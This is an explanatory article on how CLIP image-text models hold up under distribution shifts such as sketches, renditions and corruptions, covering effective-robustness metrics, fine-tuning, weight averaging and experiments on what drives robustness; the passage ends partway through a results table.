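# CLIP's robustness to distribution shift and its failure on typographic attacks

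## What is CLIP, and how is its robustness measured?

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) is a neural network that OpenAI published in 2021. It turns pictures and text into vectors (lists of numbers), and OpenAI trained it so that a picture's vector lies close to the vector of a caption that fits it. CLIP can then sort pictures into new categories without further training, by finding the category name whose vector is closest to each picture's vector.

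CLIP has become a standard case in the study of robustness, or how well a model keeps its accuracy when the pictures change. It recognises objects in sketches, cartoons and sculptures far better than models trained on labelled photographs do, but a word on a note stuck to an object can switch its answer to that word. Both facts matter beyond CLIP because engineers have built it and its successors into many other systems. *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) lists image search, image generators and large vision-language models (language models that receive images through a vision encoder and answer in text), along with uses in healthcare, remote sensing and content moderation. The term "CLIP-type encoder" means any image encoder trained the way CLIP was, including the open reproductions known as OpenCLIP and Google's SigLIP.

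### From class labels to captions

Before CLIP, most image classifiers learned from fixed labels, usually from ImageNet, a collection of photographs that people had sorted by hand into object categories. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the yearly competition based on this collection, which began in 2010. Most researchers use a subset of ImageNet with 1,000 classes and about 1.3 million training images. In comparisons with CLIP, a supervised model is a classifier trained on images with fixed class labels like these. Its final layer has one output per class, and the model predicts the class with the highest output.

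Such a model has two practical drawbacks, according to OpenAI's announcement page, *CLIP*. Labels are expensive to produce, and the full ImageNet project needed more than 25,000 workers to annotate 14 million images. Also, a model with 1,000 outputs can name only 1,000 things, so a new task requires new labelled pictures and a new output layer.

OpenAI replaced the labels with text that already accompanied pictures on the internet. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes a training set of 400 million image-text pairs. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which output vectors with the same number of dimensions, called embeddings. Cosine similarity measures how close two embeddings are. It is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

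Training proceeds in batches of N = 32,768 pairs. At each step the two encoders embed all the images and all the texts in the batch, and the program computes the cosine similarity of every image with every text. The result is a square table with just over a billion entries. The N entries on the diagonal belong to true pairs, and all the others are mismatches. Write c(i, j) for the similarity of image i and text j, and s for a scaling factor that the model also learns. The loss for image i is then

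loss(i) = −ln [ exp(s · c(i, i)) / Σⱼ exp(s · c(i, j)) ]

The fraction inside the brackets is the probability that the model assigns to the right text out of all 32,768. The loss is small when the true pair has a much higher similarity than every mismatch in its row. The program computes the same quantity for each text over all the images, averages the results, and adjusts both encoders to lower the average. Researchers call this type of loss contrastive because it pulls matching pairs together and pushes mismatched pairs apart.

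OpenAI expected that an encoder could do well at this only if it learned to recognise a wide range of visual concepts and connect them with their names. The formula doesn't restrict the encoder to objects, so learning any feature of a picture that helps to find the right text lowers the loss, such as a shape, a background or a drawing style.

### Classification without training examples

Zero-shot classification means choosing the class whose text description is closest to the image, without training on labelled examples from that task. The user puts each class name into a sentence such as "A photo of a {label}.", because captions on the internet are more often sentences than single words. The text encoder embeds the sentences, and the image encoder embeds the picture. The program computes the cosine similarity between the image embedding and each sentence embedding, multiplies the similarities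 by the scale s, and applies softmax. Softmax raises e to the power of each number and divides each result by their total, so the outputs are positive and sum to one.

Here is an invented example. The picture shows an apple, the user has offered two classes, and the similarities are 0.27 for "apple" and 0.22 for "iPod". OpenAI capped the scale at 100 during training; at that value the two numbers become 27 and 22, and the probability of "apple" is

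e²⁷ / (e²⁷ + e²²) = 1 / (1 + e⁻⁵) ≈ 0.993

or about 99.3%. Without the scaling the same two similarities would give 51%. So a confident-looking percentage can rest on a small difference between embeddings. If some change to the picture raised the similarity with "iPod" from 0.22 to 0.30 and left the other alone, "apple" would drop to about 5%.

The procedure also has no "none of these" option. Softmax divides all the probability among the classes the user lists, so a class that isn't listed cannot be chosen, however well it fits. OpenAI notes that the wording of the class descriptions can affect the result, and that users sometimes have to find good wording by trial and error.

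### Inside the image encoder

OpenAI trained some versions of CLIP with convolutional networks, the older standard for images, as the image encoder, and others with vision transformers, which gave the most accurate models. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer. Three parts of its design recur in studies of where in CLIP written text has its effect.

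The network first cuts the image into square patches. An image of 224 by 224 pixels yields 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The network converts each patch into a vector and adds a vector that encodes the patch's position. It then puts another vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence. This token doesn't correspond to any part of the image.

The sequence passes through a stack of layers, each with several attention heads working in parallel. For each position, a head computes weights over all the positions. These weights sum to one and determine how much information the head takes from each position. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) gives the example of a cat, for which the class token should draw on the patches with the head, the tail and the whiskers. After the heads, a small network processes each position separately. Attention and this network each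 add their output to the position's existing vector. The "Base" model has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and the "Large" model has 24 layers with 16 heads each.

After the last layer, the class token represents the whole picture, and CLIP applies one more linear step to turn it into the image embedding. The class token starts out the same for every picture, so all the information it holds about a particular picture, including any words the picture contains, comes through attention heads. Researchers can examine or switch off those heads one by one.

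### Natural and synthetic shifts

A distribution shift is a difference between the images a model was trained on and the images it is tested on. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes natural shifts from synthetic ones. A natural shift comes from how the test images were made or collected, and the test set contains only unmodified images. Researchers create a synthetic shift by modifying existing images to test robustness, for instance with noise, blur or simulated fog.

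Most of the work on CLIP's robustness uses natural shifts, and the same few test sets recur in it. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, use these five:

| Test set | Contents |
| --- | --- |
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs from a repetition of ImageNet's original collection procedure |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches of the ImageNet classes |
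| ImageNet-R | Renditions (art, patterns and the like) of 200 ImageNet classes |
| ObjectNet | Household objects against random backgrounds, rotated and from unusual viewpoints |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs selected because a ResNet-50, a common supervised model, had misclassified them |

Unlike the other test sets, ImageNet-A consists of natural images selected because a model misclassified them, and researchers often analyse it separately.

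An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image's pixel values, often invisible to people, that is computed to make a model err. It counts as a synthetic shift. In Taori and colleagues' tests, the limits on how far each colour value could move ranged from half a step to two steps on a scale of 255.

A typographic attack places readable, misleading text in an image or scene so that the model reports what is written. Hufe and colleagues digitally overlay class names on existing pictures, while *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a paper on household robots, deals with printed text in the physical scene. The attacker needs only a word, called the attack word, and no calculation or access to the model's internals. The attack has features of both natural and synthetic shifts. A photograph of an apple with a paper note on it is an unmodified image, but somebody arranged the scene to cause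 an error, unlike with sketches or odd camera angles.

### Effective robustness

Comparing two models only by their accuracy on a shifted test set is misleading, because a high score may reflect nothing more than general accuracy. Models that do better on ImageNet usually do better on the shifted sets too. Taori and colleagues illustrate the problem with a made-up example in which one model scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second model is one point more accurate on the shifted test, but its accuracy fell by 14 points under the shift, compared with 5 for the first.

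Their solution is to ask how a model compares with what its ImageNet accuracy would lead one to expect. Write acc₁(f) for the accuracy of model f on the standard test set and acc₂(f) for its accuracy on the shifted one. If the shifted set covers only some of the 1,000 classes, acc₁ uses the same subset, to keep the two figures comparable. Effective robustness is

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where β(x) is the accuracy on the shifted set that one would expect from an ordinary model with standard accuracy x.

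To find β, the researchers take many supervised models that learned from the standard ImageNet training set alone and include no special measures for robustness (Taori and colleagues had 78 of them). They plot each model as a point, with standard accuracy across and shifted accuracy upwards, and fit a line. They do not fit it to the percentages themselves, but first apply the logit transformation, logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)). Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, write the result out as

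β(x) = expit(w · logit(x) + b)

where expit is the inverse of the logit, w is the slope of the line and b its intercept. The transformation stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Going from 50% to 55% adds 0.20 on the logit scale, going from 90% to 95% adds 0.75, which fits the experience that the last few points are the hardest to gain. The main argument for it is empirical, however: Taori and colleagues found that the points lay closest to a straight line on this scale.

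Another invented case shows the arithmetic. Let the slope be 1 and the intercept −1.5, and let a model score 76% on ImageNet.

- logit(0.76) = ln(0.76 / 0.24) ≈ 1.15
- 1.15 − 1.5 = −0.35
- expit(−0.35) ≈ 0.41

For a model with 76% accuracy on ImageNet, the line predicts about 41% on the shifted set. If the model scores 60% there, its effective robustness is 19 percentage points. For a model with 85% on ImageNet, the line predicts 56%, so the same score of 60% gives an effective robustness of 4 points. Effective robustness measures how a model compares with other models, so it can be high even when the model loses accuracy on the shifted set, as the 76% model does by 16 points.

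A high ρ is not enough to make a model useful, because ρ can rise while the model gets worse. Suppose modifying a model on the line lowers its accuracy from 76% to 60% on ImageNet and from 41% to 35% on the shifted test. The line predicts 25% shifted accuracy for a model with 60% on ImageNet, so ρ rises from 0 to 10 points even though the model makes more errors on both tests. Taori and colleagues therefore also define relative robustness, τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f), the change in shifted accuracy from an original model f to its modified version f′. Here τ is −6 points. CLIP is not a modified version of a supervised model, so comparisons between the two rely mostly on ρ.

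This is where the choice of ImageNet as the starting point becomes delicate. For a supervised ImageNet model, the ImageNet test set resembles the training data. For CLIP it does not, at least not to the same degree. Shi and colleagues point out that a model tends to score lower on a test that does not match its training data; the line then predicts a low shifted accuracy for it, and ρ comes out large. They demonstrated the problem with models trained on ImageNet and CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million captioned pictures. Measured against ImageNet accuracy, the YFCC models looked more robust on ImageNetV2. Measured against accuracy on held-out YFCC pictures, the ImageNet models mostly did. Their remedy is to predict the shifted accuracy from both scores at once, with a plane in place of the line:

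β(x, y) = expit(w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b)

This requires a test set that matches each model's training data. The studies that first reported large effective robustness for CLIP used only ImageNet for this, so their figures measure CLIP's advantage over ImageNet-trained models with the same ImageNet score.

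## How much better is CLIP than supervised models on sketches, cartoons and other renditions?

In the 2021 paper that introduced CLIP, OpenAI reported that the best CLIP model correctly classified 88.9% of the images in ImageNet-R, a test set of paintings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions. A supervised model with the same accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs classified 37.7% correctly. Later work supports CLIP's lead on renditions, but on most other kinds of shifted image, its lead depends heavily on which supervised model it is compared with.

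### The 2021 comparison

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* reports results for seven natural distribution shifts. Five are the test sets already described. The other two, ImageNet-Vid and Youtube-BB, consist of video frames, in which an object may blur, turn or move partly out of view. Researchers calculate a lenient score, which counts each frame on its own, and a strict score, which counts a frame as correct only if the model also gets the neighbouring frames right, up to ten away. OpenAI averaged the two scores.

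The main comparison is between the best CLIP model, a large vision transformer that takes 336-by-336-pixel images, and ResNet-101, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet labels. Both score 76.2% on ImageNet, so the difference between their scores on a shifted test set is roughly the difference in their effective robustness.

| Test set | ResNet-101 (%) | Zero-shot CLIP (%) | Difference (points) |
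| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 76.2 | 0 |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3 | 70.1 | +5.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2 | 60.2 | +35.0 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6 | 72.3 | +39.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7 | 88.9 | +51.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7 | 77.1 | +74.4 |

The largest difference, on ImageNet-A, is the least informative. ImageNet-A consists of pictures that a ResNet-50 misclassified, and ResNet-101 is a deeper version of that network, so its 2.7% accuracy is largely a result of how the pictures were chosen. CLIP's smallest gain, less than 6 points, is on ImageNetV2, which repeats ImageNet's own collection procedure.

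Neither rendition set is defined by such a selection, and CLIP's lead on both is large. Its error rate is 11.1% on ImageNet-R, compared with 62.3% for the supervised model, and 39.8% on ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 74.8%. Some of the difference between the two sets probably comes from the number of classes, since a model chooses among 200 on ImageNet-R and 1,000 on ImageNet-Sketch. The smaller number of classes is also why CLIP can score higher on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet, so the higher score doesn't necessarily mean that renditions are easier for it than photographs.

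The table shows the scores of OpenAI's best CLIP model, and smaller versions do much worse. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the widely used "Base" model with 16-pixel patches. That model scored 66.7% on ImageNet, 74.0% on ImageNet-R, 46.1% on ImageNet-Sketch and 47.9% on ImageNet-A. Its scores on the two rendition sets, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, are about 14 or 15 points below the best model's.

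OpenAI reported that CLIP reduces the "robustness gap" by up to 75%. The robustness gap is the difference between a model's accuracy on ImageNet and its average accuracy on the seven shifted sets, with the ImageNet figure restricted to the classes that each shifted set contains. If a supervised model lost 40 points, for example, a 75% reduction would mean that CLIP lost 10. The 75% figure is the largest reduction among the CLIP models that OpenAI tested.

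A small part of CLIP's average lead comes from the freedom to name the classes, which has little to do with vision. Youtube-BB has a broad "person" class that ImageNet lacks, so to score a supervised model, researchers have to count its predictions for "baseball player", "bridegroom" and "scuba diver" as "person". With CLIP, they can write "person" in the class description. When OpenAI used each test set's own class names, CLIP's accuracy rose by 26.9 points on Youtube-BB, 8.3 on ImageNet-Vid and 2.3 on ObjectNet. It did not change on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, so this advantage plays no part in the results on renditions.

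### Fitting CLIP to ImageNet

One hypothesis is that supervised models lose so much accuracy on these test sets because a model trained on ImageNet can raise its score by using patterns that hold only within ImageNet, such as a background that happens to appear with an object there. OpenAI compared such a model to a student who prepares for an exam by studying only past years' questions. Zero-shot CLIP does not train on the ImageNet training set, so it cannot learn those patterns from it. OpenAI noted in a footnote that CLIP could still use misleading patterns that its own training data share with the test images.

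OpenAI tested the hypothesis by giving CLIP the ImageNet training set after all. The researchers left the image encoder as it was and fitted a new final classifier to its outputs by logistic regression, a standard method that learns one set of weights per class. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, a gain that had taken the field about three years to make. Accuracy on ImageNetV2 rose by 5.8 points. On the two video sets it hardly moved, and on the other four it fell:

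- ImageNet-R: −4.7 points
- ObjectNet: −3.8 points
- ImageNet-Sketch: −2.8 points
- ImageNet-A: −1.9 points

The average accuracy over all seven shifted sets fell slightly. CLIP's gains from the ImageNet photographs were mostly limited to photographs collected in the same way.

The absolute losses in accuracy are modest. After the fitting, CLIP still classified about 84% of ImageNet-R correctly, more than twice ResNet-101's score. But OpenAI found that CLIP had lost almost all of its advantage in effective robustness, and that the fitted models were about level with the best earlier ImageNet models. Effective robustness fell more than accuracy because the expected score rose with CLIP's ImageNet accuracy. On the invented reference line used earlier, a rise in ImageNet accuracy like CLIP's lowers a model's effective robustness by about 15 points even if it makes no additional errors on the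 shifted images.

The losses also appear gradually. OpenAI fitted classifiers with 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 labelled photographs per class, and then with the whole training set. With few examples, the classifiers had higher effective robustness than existing supervised models, but it shrank as the number of examples grew. At 16 examples per class, the fitted classifier had the same ImageNet accuracy as zero-shot CLIP but lower accuracy on the shifted sets.

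Both classifiers use the same fixed encoder, so the difference must come from the last step, not from a change in how the encoder represents sketches or cartoons. Zero-shot CLIP compares an image with the embedding of a class description, while the fitted classifier compares it with a direction learned from ImageNet photographs. A direction learned from photographs of bananas apparently fits a drawing of a banana less well than the text embedding does. OpenAI did not claim to know the reason, and left open whether the effect was specific to CLIP and ImageNet.

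### Fine-tuning and weight averaging

Engineers often go further than OpenAI did and fine-tune the whole network, continuing to train all its weights on labelled examples of their own task. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) measured how this affects the large CLIP model and proposed a remedy called WiSE-FT (weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning). The table gives accuracy in percent. The figures differ slightly from OpenAI's because the team used a separate implementation and, on ObjectNet, ImageNet's class names.

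| Test set | Zero-shot | New classifier only | All weights fine-tuned | WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 76.6 | 85.2 | 86.2 | 86.8 |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.5 | 75.8 | 76.8 | 79.5 |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0 | 85.3 | 79.8 | 89.4 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.9 | 58.7 | 57.9 | 64.7 |
| ObjectNet | 69.1 | 67.2 | 63.3 | 71.1 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7 | 76.1 | 65.4 | 79.9 |
| Average of the five shifted sets | 73.4 | 72.6 | 68.6 | 76.9 |

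Fine-tuning all the weights adds only one point on ImageNet compared with a new classifier, but lowers accuracy by another 5.5 points on ImageNet-R and by more than 10 on ImageNet-A. An engineer who looked only at ImageNet accuracy would miss these losses. In another experiment, two training runs that differed only in the learning rate (the size of the steps used to update the weights) ended 0.3 points apart on ImageNet but as much as 8 points apart under distribution shift.

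The remedy takes two steps. First, fine-tune the model as usual. Then take the original weights θ₀ and the fine-tuned weights θ₁, and compute a weighted average of each pair of corresponding numbers:

θ(α) = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ₁

The result is the zero-shot model at α = 0 and the fine-tuned model at α = 1. Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 when there is no reason to prefer another value. The averaged model is a single network of the same size, so it takes no extra computation to use. The final classifier can be averaged too, because zero-shot CLIP uses the text embeddings of the class descriptions as its classifier weights, and fine-tuning starts from them.

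It is surprising that this works, because averaging the weights of two networks that started from different random values usually gives a network no better than guessing. Here the fine-tuned model began as the zero-shot model, and Wortsman and colleagues found that accuracy stays high all along the straight line between the two sets of weights. They don't have a full explanation, but the simpler case where only the final classifier changes gives some insight, because averaging the weights then amounts to averaging the outputs of two models. On ImageNet the fine-tuned classifier has the larger margin between its first and second choices, while under distribution shift the zero-shot classifier does. When the two disagree, the average therefore tends to match the classifier that is better on that kind of image. On all the shifted sets except ImageNetV2, the zero-shot answer prevailed more often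 than it lost.

WiSE-FT recovers the accuracy lost in fine-tuning, and on ImageNet-Sketch it scores almost 4 points higher than zero-shot CLIP. On ImageNet-R it gains only 0.4 points over zero-shot, while ImageNet accuracy rises by ten. Because the accuracy expected on ImageNet-R rises with ImageNet accuracy, CLIP's effective robustness there is still lower than it was before fine-tuning. The best value of α also varies with the target, and Wortsman and colleagues leave open how to find it. Outside ImageNet, WiSE-FT improved accuracy under shift over ordinary fine-tuning by 3.5 points on satellite images and 6.2 on photographs from wildlife cameras, although zero-shot CLIP had started below 30% on both.

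### Against stronger supervised models

ResNet-101 was a fair match for CLIP by ImageNet accuracy, but it was far from the best supervised model available. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (Vishniakov, Shen and Liu, 2024) compared models of equal size. It tested a supervised version and an OpenCLIP version of two network designs, a vision transformer and ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. The supervised versions were trained on ImageNet-21K, a much larger labelled collection, and then on the usual 1,000 classes. The OpenCLIP versions were trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned images from the web. On ImageNet, the supervised models scored 85.5% and the CLIP models 67.0% and 66.3%.

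The supervised models were more accurate than CLIP on most of the robustness tests, including ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and the artificially corrupted images of ImageNet-C. CLIP was more accurate only on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Vishniakov and colleagues attribute the supervised models' advantage to their training on ImageNet's classes, which all these tests use. They add that CLIP models with more training data might do better.

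This is consistent with the 2021 figures. OpenAI compared accuracy under shift at equal ImageNet accuracy, whereas Vishniakov and colleagues made no such adjustment. The supervised models' 18-point lead on ImageNet is enough to put them ahead on most shifted sets, but CLIP was still ahead on the renditions. That is better evidence of a specific strength with renditions than its 51-point lead over ResNet-101, because it doesn't depend on a reference line or a weak comparison model.

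The same study also shows how a relative measure can flatter CLIP. It used ImageNet-X, a set of human annotations that mark which ImageNet pictures have an unusual pose, texture, style and so on. For each of these factors, the error ratio is

error ratio = (1 − accuracy on pictures with the factor) / (1 − overall accuracy)

CLIP had the lower ratios, which means its mistakes were spread more evenly over easy and difficult pictures, but it made more mistakes overall. The vision transformer version of CLIP had an error rate of 33%, compared with 14.5% for the supervised version. At a ratio of 1.5, CLIP would get about half of the marked pictures wrong, and the supervised model would get 22% wrong.

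Sketches keep an object's outline but lose most of its surface texture, so a further experiment may help explain the results on them. Vishniakov and colleagues tested the models on pictures that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. The CLIP models classified by shape more often than the supervised models did, by 7 percentage points for one design and 12 for the other. But the CLIP vision transformer chose the shape in only 46.4% of cases, so this preference is unlikely to be the whole explanation. On ImageNet-R, CLIP got more answers right than the supervised models but was overconfident, assigning its answers probabilities that were too high.

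### Is ImageNet a fair reference point?

The choice of supervised model to compare with CLIP matters so much because CLIP has no single obvious ImageNet score to match. Shi and colleagues showed that a model tends to look robust when the reference test set doesn't match its training data. OpenAI's results give an idea of how large the effect could be. The best CLIP model scores 76.2% zero-shot, so it would be compared with ResNet-101. With a classifier fitted to ImageNet, the same encoder scores 85.4%, so it would be compared with a model like the supervised ones that Vishniakov and colleagues tested.

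Both pairings are defensible. The zero-shot score is relevant to anyone who plans to use CLIP zero-shot, but there is reason to prefer the fitted score when judging the encoder's features, because the low zero-shot score partly reflects a mismatch between ImageNet's labels and the captions CLIP learned from. On ImageNetV2, the set closest to ImageNet, whether CLIP leads depends on the pairing. On sketches and other renditions CLIP leads either way, though its lead over a strong supervised model is probably much smaller than 35 or 51 points.

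A related problem is that researchers assembled most of these test sets to expose weaknesses of models trained on ImageNet, and a model with different training data may have different weaknesses. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built a test around CLIP's weaknesses. A spurious feature is something in the picture that often appears with a class but isn't part of it, such as snow around a polar bear. Their dataset, CounterAnimal, has photographs of 45 ImageNet animal classes. According to *SwordBench* (2026), a later benchmark that reuses the dataset, the photographs come from the nature-observation app iNaturalist, and the makers removed unclear ones by hand. One group shows each animal in a common setting, and the other shows it in a less common but plausible one, such as polar bears on grass. The drop in accuracy from the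 first group to the second is meant to measure how much a model relies on the background.

CLIP models' accuracy dropped notably, whether they were trained on OpenAI's data or on LAION. Wang and colleagues found that the same backgrounds had limited influence on models trained on ImageNet, some of which were more robust than CLIP on this test. They also argue theoretically that the contrastive training objective gives no additional protection against spurious features. If a background and an animal occur together in the training pictures, the background helps to find the right caption, so the model learns to use it. Larger models and better-filtered training data reduced the problem.

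ImageNet-A collects photographs that a supervised model got wrong, while CounterAnimal is organised around cues that mislead CLIP. Each makes its target look bad, so neither can show which way of training is more robust in general. But CounterAnimal does refute the idea that CLIP is robust simply because it avoids spurious features, since CLIP relies on some that the older tests were not designed to detect.

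Two later papers dispute that the background causes the whole drop. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) applied a method that separates the object from its background before classification. If the background caused the errors, removing it should close the gap between the two groups of photographs, but for some CLIP models the gap hardly changed, staying at about 10 points for one and 6 for another. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) masked groups of related image regions and recorded how the model's answer changed. It traced the errors mainly to unusual viewpoints, the size of the animal in the picture and confusion between similar species. An animal in an unusual place may well be photographed from farther away or from a different angle, so the two groups probably differ in more than their backgrounds. The drop in accuracy therefore overstates CLIP's reliance on backgrounds.

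*From What to How* (2025) found CLIP less susceptible to spurious correlations than linear classifiers. It identified more than 220 failure cases by searching for internal components that contributed unexpectedly strongly to confident predictions of an ImageNet class. But CLIP did significantly worse than the linear classifiers when a class name had two meanings, such as "crane" (the bird or the machine), and when the image contained text.

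### Later models and newer tests

The best models have cut the error rate on ImageNet-R from CLIP's 11% to around 3 or 4%. BASIC, a larger Google model of the same general type as CLIP, reached 95.7% zero-shot accuracy by the end of 2021. A later version of BASIC ranks first on the leaderboard *Zero-Shot Transfer Image Classification on ImageNet-R* with 96.8%, followed by CoCa (2022) with 96.5%. The top six models are within about one point of each other, so the test is no longer a good way to distinguish between the best models.

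Small CLIP models still make many errors on renditions. Test-time adaptation tries to reduce these errors by using the unlabelled images a model receives to adjust its predictions. Huang and colleagues compared more than 20 such methods on the "Base" model. Shifting the text embeddings of the classes gave the best result on ImageNet-R, raising accuracy from 74.0% to 79.3%. On ImageNet-Sketch, the best method estimates how common each class is among the incoming images, and it raised accuracy from 46.1% to 52.1%. Both methods also improved ordinary ImageNet accuracy by about 4 points, so much of the gain isn't specific to renditions. The methods are also unreliable, since one that helped on ImageNet-R lowered the score on sketches by 10 points.

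Huang and colleagues also found that CLIP's robustness to renditions does not extend to every other kind of change. On ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur, simulated weather and compression errors to ImageNet photographs, the same CLIP model averaged 25.5%, 41 points below its ImageNet score. It had scored higher on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet, though with fewer classes to choose from. None of the adaptation methods raised the ImageNet-C score above 31%.

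For models trained on web images, high scores on the older tests are hard to interpret anyway. Blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures are common on the web, and so are drawings, so a good score may reflect familiarity rather than an ability to cope with the unfamiliar. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, tried to construct pictures that even a web-trained model is unlikely to have met. They applied six artificial distortions to ImageNet photographs:

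- Mosaic: small pictures of similar colour replace the tiles of the image.
- Glitched: horizontal strips and colour channels shift out of place.
- Vertical lines: bent line segments keep the colours but break up the contours.
- Geometric shapes: squares, circles and stars cover parts of the object.
- Stickers: patches from other images lie on top of it.
- Luminance checkerboard: the brightness changes from one grid cell to the next.

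Each distortion comes in five strengths. At the strongest, either people or a standard vision transformer does no better than chance. To compare models with people, Li and colleagues merged 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as "bird", "boat" and "chair", with 273 pictures in each. That makes about 131,000 distorted images.

The LAION-C paper gives three pieces of evidence that its images are less familiar than ImageNet-C's. Searching the LAION collection easily turned up examples of ImageNet-C's corruptions. The models tested scored much lower on LAION-C than on ImageNet-C with the same 16 classes. The Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far apart two sets of images are in a network's feature space, was about 70 between LAION and LAION-C and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. The second piece of evidence is the weakest, since a test can be difficult without being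 unfamiliar. For example, a picture covered with stickers is hard partly because less of the object is visible.

Li and colleagues tested 58 models on LAION-C, and tested the multimodal chatbot models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a subset of its images. LAION-C separated the models much better than older tests. Among nine models trained on the same two-billion-image version of LAION, scores had a standard deviation of about 27 points, compared with an average of about 10 on other common tests. Training on web images therefore doesn't guarantee robustness to unfamiliar distortions.

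The models did better in the comparison with people. In a laboratory, nineteen students classified 11,400 distorted pictures in all, with two and a half seconds to look at each. The best models matched or exceeded the best of these students, whereas people had been ahead in earlier similar studies. So at least some web-trained models can deal with pictures that were probably rare in their training data. This is only indirect evidence about CLIP's zero-shot classification, however, because the large web-trained models in this study had been trained further on ImageNet labels, the same step that lowered CLIP's accuracy on sketches and other renditions in 2021.

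## Does the advantage come from language, from the training method or from the images?

Most of CLIP's robustness advantage comes from its training images. Models trained on the same images are similarly robust whether they learn from captions or class labels, and changing the images makes a larger difference. Language helps mainly by making a huge and varied collection of images usable for training, although there is some evidence that detailed captions also add robustness.

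CLIP differed from earlier supervised models in several ways, so its scores alone could not show which difference mattered. OpenAI had already found that the network's design and size did not affect CLIP's effective robustness, meaning its accuracy under distribution shift beyond what its ImageNet accuracy predicts. Fang and colleagues examined five other possible causes: the number of training images, the choice of images, the captions used in training, the text prompts used for classification, and the contrastive loss.

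They cited earlier work to rule out the number of images as the cause. Taori and colleagues, among others, had shown that training on a random part of a dataset lowers a model's accuracy on both the standard and the shifted test, so the model moves down along the same line. On this evidence, CLIP's 400 million training pairs help explain its high accuracy but not its effective robustness.

### Captions and labels on the same photographs

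To isolate the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues needed images with both captions and reliable labels. Many of ImageNet's photographs came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and an older release of ImageNet listed their web addresses. The researchers used these addresses to retrieve the titles, descriptions and tags that Flickr users had given their pictures. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-Captions, pairs 463,622 ImageNet training images with their original text. The text contains the name of the image's class for 94% of the images.

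They then trained a small version of CLIP, with a ResNet-50 image encoder, on the images and their text. For comparison, they trained the same image encoder, with a final classification layer, on the images and their labels. They repeated both kinds of training on smaller parts of the dataset, which let them compare models with similar ImageNet accuracy. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
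| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Captions, 60% of the images | 23.0 | 17.6 | 8.0 | 1.6 | 6.6 |
| Labels, 20% of the images | 22.8 | 18.4 | 8.3 | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| Captions, all the images | 31.5 | 24.0 | 10.9 | 2.7 | 9.1 |
| Labels, 30% of the images | 29.3 | 23.1 | 10.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 |

In the first pair, the label-trained model does slightly better on both rendition sets. In the second pair, the label-trained model matches the caption-trained one on ImageNet-R and beats it on ImageNet-Sketch, despite scoring lower on ImageNet. The caption-trained models lead by 2 or 3 points on ObjectNet, but captions gave no advantage on renditions, where OpenAI's CLIP has its clearest lead. Reaching 23% on ImageNet also took three times as many images with captions as with labels.

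Fang and colleagues tested whether a text encoder might need to see far more text before it helps. They combined OpenAI's text encoder, already trained on 400 million pairs, with a new, untrained image encoder. ImageNet accuracy rose from 31.5% to 35.6%, or to 38.3% when they kept the text encoder fixed, but effective robustness did not increase.

Another test replaced every caption with a standard sentence such as "A photo of a payphone." A model trained on these sentences reached 50.5% accuracy on ImageNet, close to the 48.7% from ordinary label training. So the caption-trained model's low accuracy came from the additional text in the captions, not from the contrastive loss. The standard sentences did not improve robustness either.

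### Different photographs, almost no language

The second main experiment used YFCC-15M, a dataset of 14.8 million Flickr images with English titles or descriptions. CLIP models trained on this dataset are more robust than ImageNet models. Fang and colleagues tried to get the same robustness from these images with as little language as possible.

They began with an encoder that other researchers had trained with SimCLR, a method that uses only images. SimCLR makes two altered versions of each picture, for instance by cropping it or changing its colours. The encoder learns to give the two versions similar embeddings that differ from those of other pictures.

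The researchers then labeled the pictures by searching their titles and descriptions for the names of ImageNet classes. They kept only pictures whose text named exactly one class, and used that class as the label. This left 1.7 million images, about 11% of the dataset, and they trained the encoder on these as an ordinary classifier.

| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet (%) | Average under shift (%) |
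| --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | 37.9 | 19.9 |
| SimCLR, then classification | 35.7 | 18.8 |

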